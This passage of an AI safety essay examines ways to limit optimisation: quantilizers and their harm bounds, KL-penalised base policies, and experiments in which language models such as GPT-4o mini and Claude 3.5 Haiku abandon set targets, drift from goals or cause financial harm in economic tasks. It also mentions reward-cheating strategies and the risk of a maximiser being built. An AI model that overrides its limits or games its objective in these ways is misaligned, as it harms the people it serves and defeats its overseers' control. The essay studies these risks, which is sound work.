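Suppose the people who usually operate the railway switches cause a crash 1 percent of the time and each of the other three outcomes 33 percent of the time. A quantilizer with q = 0.34 keeps only the crash and the outcome where both trains go straight. It causes a crash about 3 percent of the time and otherwise does what people want. With q = 0.01, it keeps only the crash, so it causes one every time.

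The safety guarantee follows from step 4. Let γ(a) be the base probability of action a and c(a) the harm it does, which is never negative. The quantilizer takes a with a probability of at most γ(a)/q, so

expected harm ≤ Σ (γ(a)/q) × c(a) = (1/q) × expected harm under the base distribution

This holds however wrong the objective is, even if the designers do not know what the harm might be. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises Taylor's example of a maximiser whose objective is to make money on the stock market and gives no weight to avoiding a market crash. A quantilizer whose base distribution was the behaviour of ordinary traders would cause crashes at most 1/q times as often as those traders do.

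If q is 0.01 and the base distribution leads to disaster once in a million decisions, the quantilizer's disaster rate is at most one in ten thousand. That may be tolerable for a single decision. But over ten thousand decisions, the expected number of disasters could reach one, so the guarantee no longer limits the probability of a disaster. If the disasters were independent, the chance of at least one could be 63 percent, compared with 1 percent under the base distribution.

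The problem is worse when harm comes from a combination of steps. Suppose a disaster requires three particular steps in a row, and a person would take each one time in a hundred. People would then cause the disaster once in a million attempts. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 that chose each step separately would be certain to take all three if each made up the top-scoring 1 percent of the options at that point. If it chose the whole sequence at once, the chance of disaster would again be at most one in ten thousand.

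How much value the system gives up depends on the errors in its scores. The table gives the approximate average true value of the plans a quantilizer chooses from those used earlier to compare normal and heavy-tailed errors.

| q | Normal errors | Heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 0.01 | 1.9 | 0.7 |
| 0.001 | 2.4 | 0.3 |
| 0.000001 | 3.5 | 0.03 |

Lowering q always increases true value when errors are normally distributed, but when they are heavy-tailed, the best q is around 0.1, and a system ten times as selective loses nearly half the benefit. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) uses a similar threshold. It must be set by hand, and the paper lists how an agent could adjust it itself as an open problem.

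The designers also need a base distribution. *Embedded Agency* compares quantilization to picking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. The pick is very likely safe, even if you cannot vouch for any particular apple. But the paper leaves open where trusted distributions come from. Human behaviour is the obvious candidate, and it works best for tasks that people already do fairly well.

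A quantilizer is much less useful for the things people want from a superintelligence. Suppose that a researcher has a one in a billion chance of writing down a cure for some disease. A quantilizer would be likely to write it down only if q were about a billionth. The upper limit on the probability of a one-in-a-million disaster would then be 1,000, which is no limit because a probability can't exceed 1. Human behaviour also includes some dangerous things that are common. AI researchers regularly try to build more powerful systems, so a quantilizer that imitated them might well build a maximiser.

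### A penalty for straying from a base policy

A softer constraint lets the system choose any mixture of policies but penalises it for moving away from a base mixture. In the model from which they derived the minimum information in a safe objective, Marklund and colleagues have the system choose the mixture P that maximises

λ × expected proxy reward − D(P ‖ P₀)

P₀ gives equal probability to all policies that look best before anyone knows anything about the environment or the true reward. D is the KL divergence, and λ is the optimisation pressure. The solution shifts probability towards high-scoring policies using the same exponential formula as in the railway example, with λ in place of k. At λ = 0 the system follows the base mixture, P₀, which achieves the contemporary value.

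The third theorem, Goldilocks' Law, concerns proxies that contain very little information. For any amount of information above zero, some proxy containing no more than that amount does better than the base mixture at some λ above zero. The theorem requires only that some of the base policies may turn out to be better than others.

To prove this, they construct a proxy by adding random noise to a tiny multiple of the true reward. The noise favours no policy on average, so raising λ slightly above 0 shifts probability towards truly better policies. The rate of improvement at λ = 0 is proportional to the variance in true value among the base policies. But under the assumptions of their first theorem, fully maximising a proxy with so little information does worse than the base mixture. So if both sets of assumptions hold, some intermediate amount of optimisation does better than either full optimisation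 or none.

The table gives expected true value in the railway example for two starting points.

| Optimisation pressure | All four outcomes start equally likely | Crash starts at 1%, the others at 33% each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 0.26 | 0.81 |
| 20 | 0.11 | 0.73 |
| 50 | 0.006 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 0.00004 | 0.001 |

From the safer starting point, moderate pressure helps because it mostly moves probability among the three harmless outcomes, which the proxy ranks correctly. The best result is at a pressure of about 9. From the other starting point, any pressure makes things worse. This is consistent with the theorem, which shows only that *some* proxy is useful under constraint, and the designers may have a different proxy.

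The theorem also does not show which pressure is best or how much there is to gain. The proof covers only values of λ very close to 0, so the improvement could be tiny. A designer could not locate the peak in true value from the proxy score. Finding it by experiment would mean measuring true value while increasing the pressure past the peak, and with a superintelligence the damage might be permanent.

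The penalty also protects against less than a quantilizer does, because it doesn't limit how much more likely an action can become. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 can make an action at most 100 times as likely as it was under the base distribution. Without such a limit, heavy-tailed errors can make the penalty ineffective.

Marklund and colleagues add that constraining a system also limits how much value it can produce. They consider reducing the risk without this loss an important open problem.

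### Language models with goals at a set level

Developers can also tell a language model to aim for a set level and hope that it stops there. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested this on two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. Each model played four simple text games, with ten runs of 100 steps per game. At every step, the model could see its full history and a separate reward for each part of the task.

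In one game, each model had to keep a level in a simulated body close to a target by choosing how much to eat, while random changes pushed the level up or down. The model earned one point for each unit eaten. If the level was more than 10 units from the target, the model lost 10 points for each unit of distance. Both models mostly succeeded.

They did much worse in a version with two independent levels, each with a target of 100. In one run, GPT-4o mini controlled both levels at first, but from step 31 it mostly raised the second by larger and larger amounts: 15 units, then 20, then 25, up to 325 at step 99. It finished with that level 10,978 above target and the other only 3 above. By the game's formula, it gained 325 points for eating at step 99 and lost about 110,000 for exceeding the target.

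Another game had no target, but each extra unit was worth less than the last. The model divided ten units per step between two totals and lost points if the totals became unequal. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku put everything into the first total from step 11 onwards and finished with totals of 1,076 and 154. By the end it was gaining about one point per step from the harvest and losing 460 for the imbalance. Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta report in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes* that telling the models to balance the totals helped considerably but did not end the failures, and that models that began to fail usually did not recover.

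Pihlakas and Kuriakose think the failures resemble runaway optimisation. The comparison is somewhat misleading, since a real maximiser would have stopped eating as soon as it started to lose points. One of their other hypotheses, that the models were copying their own recent actions, seems to fit better. A model continuing the pattern 15, 20, 25 would choose 30 next. In the remaining game, which involved harvesting a crop that regrows, GPT-4o mini repeated a cycle of 2, 3 and 4 units instead of maximising, even when it could have taken more.

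The results show that a model can understand a limit, respect it for dozens of steps and then ignore it. How often this happens is unclear, because Pihlakas and Kuriakose published example runs and raw logs but no overall scores. They also told the models to "optimise for the best rewards", which is a poor way to ask for moderation.

Newer models may well do better. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), agents managed a simulated share portfolio with the goal of either maximising profit or minimising emissions. Models from several families strongly resisted pressure that made GPT-4o mini drift from its goal. But when they took over from GPT-4o mini after 30 steps, many continued some of its drift. Among the reasoning models, only GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 consistently returned fully to the goal. Neither goal had a set level at which to stop, so the experiment does not show whether newer models would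 stop at one.

*Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) studied agents that kept querying a source that never worked. Models with 7 to 8 billion parameters typically answered at their last action, whether they knew they had eight or sixteen. With sixteen, they made about twice as many useless queries and succeeded no more often. In *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm*, Ling, Han and Wang (2026) tested eight models on 828 economic cases and found safety violations in 8.5 to 40.6 percent of them, depending on the model. The pressure on agents came from users' requests and other actors as well as their own performance objectives, so the overall rates do not measure how much harm came from pursuing a target.

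### The cost of holding back

Limiting how strongly a system optimises reduces its benefits as well as its risks. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that weaker optimisation would restrict all of an agent's planning and execution, and does not expect the added safety to be worth the lost capability. It describes a more selective alternative, in which training ignores outcomes beyond a short horizon and relies on an overseer's approval of each step. Experiments with language-model agents suggest that this can prevent cheating strategies that need several steps. However, the overseer would have to supply the foresight, so the system would not pursue the long-term good by itself.

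Another alternative is to make the system averse to risk. A proposal discussed in a newsletter from Forethought would have AIs value each additional gain less than the last, so they could prefer a modest but certain reward to a gamble on taking over the world. The proposal describes quantilizers as similar in spirit but different in important ways. Risk aversion changes the system's objective, so it protects people only if training instils the new objective.

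Competition makes any of these limits harder to keep. A developer that restrains its system bears all of the lost performance but shares the reduction in risk with everyone. Suppose one company's quantilizer uses q = 0.1 and a rival's uses q = 0.001. With the normal errors in the earlier table, the rival's plans are worth twice as much, and customers would be right to prefer them. With heavy-tailed errors, the rival's plans are worth less than a quarter as much, but they still score higher on the measure both companies use, so the rival may look better until the damage becomes obvious. Restraining one system also doesn't by itself stop somebody else's maximiser, so restraint would probably have to apply to every developer able to build such a system.

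Setting aside moral uncertainty, Carlsmith asks how a less optimised future could be desirable, since "less optimised" sounds like another word for "worse". If the objective is certainly correct, a less optimised future is worse by that objective. People who want an acceptable outcome might still prefer it, because the best future by that objective might not include them.

The answer changes when the objective might be wrong. Suppose a moderate plan is worth 0.6 whether or not the objective is correct, while full optimisation is worth 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. Full optimisation then has the higher expected value only if the objective is more than 60 percent likely to be correct. At 90 percent, someone who cares only about expected value should still optimise fully, but someone who wants an acceptable outcome, and considers 0.6 acceptable, should choose the moderate plan because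 it avoids a 10 percent chance of ending up with nothing. If value increases in proportion to the resources used, and the moderate plan uses only one star, even a tiny chance that the objective is correct favours full optimisation. Uncertainty is therefore a good reason for restraint mainly for people who do not think a vastly larger future is worth almost any risk.

Maximising the average score across many possible objectives also allows for uncertainty, but only among the objectives somebody has thought to include. A quantilizer's guarantee covers harms nobody has thought of, provided that the trusted actions rarely cause them and the system makes few enough decisions.

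Eckersley goes further in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, arguing that a system with general intelligence should not have a utility function at all. He points to impossibility theorems in ethics that arise when several independent objectives cannot be reduced to one another. If he is right, no single function could be the correct objective, so a designer who would allow full optimisation only after finding one could never allow it.
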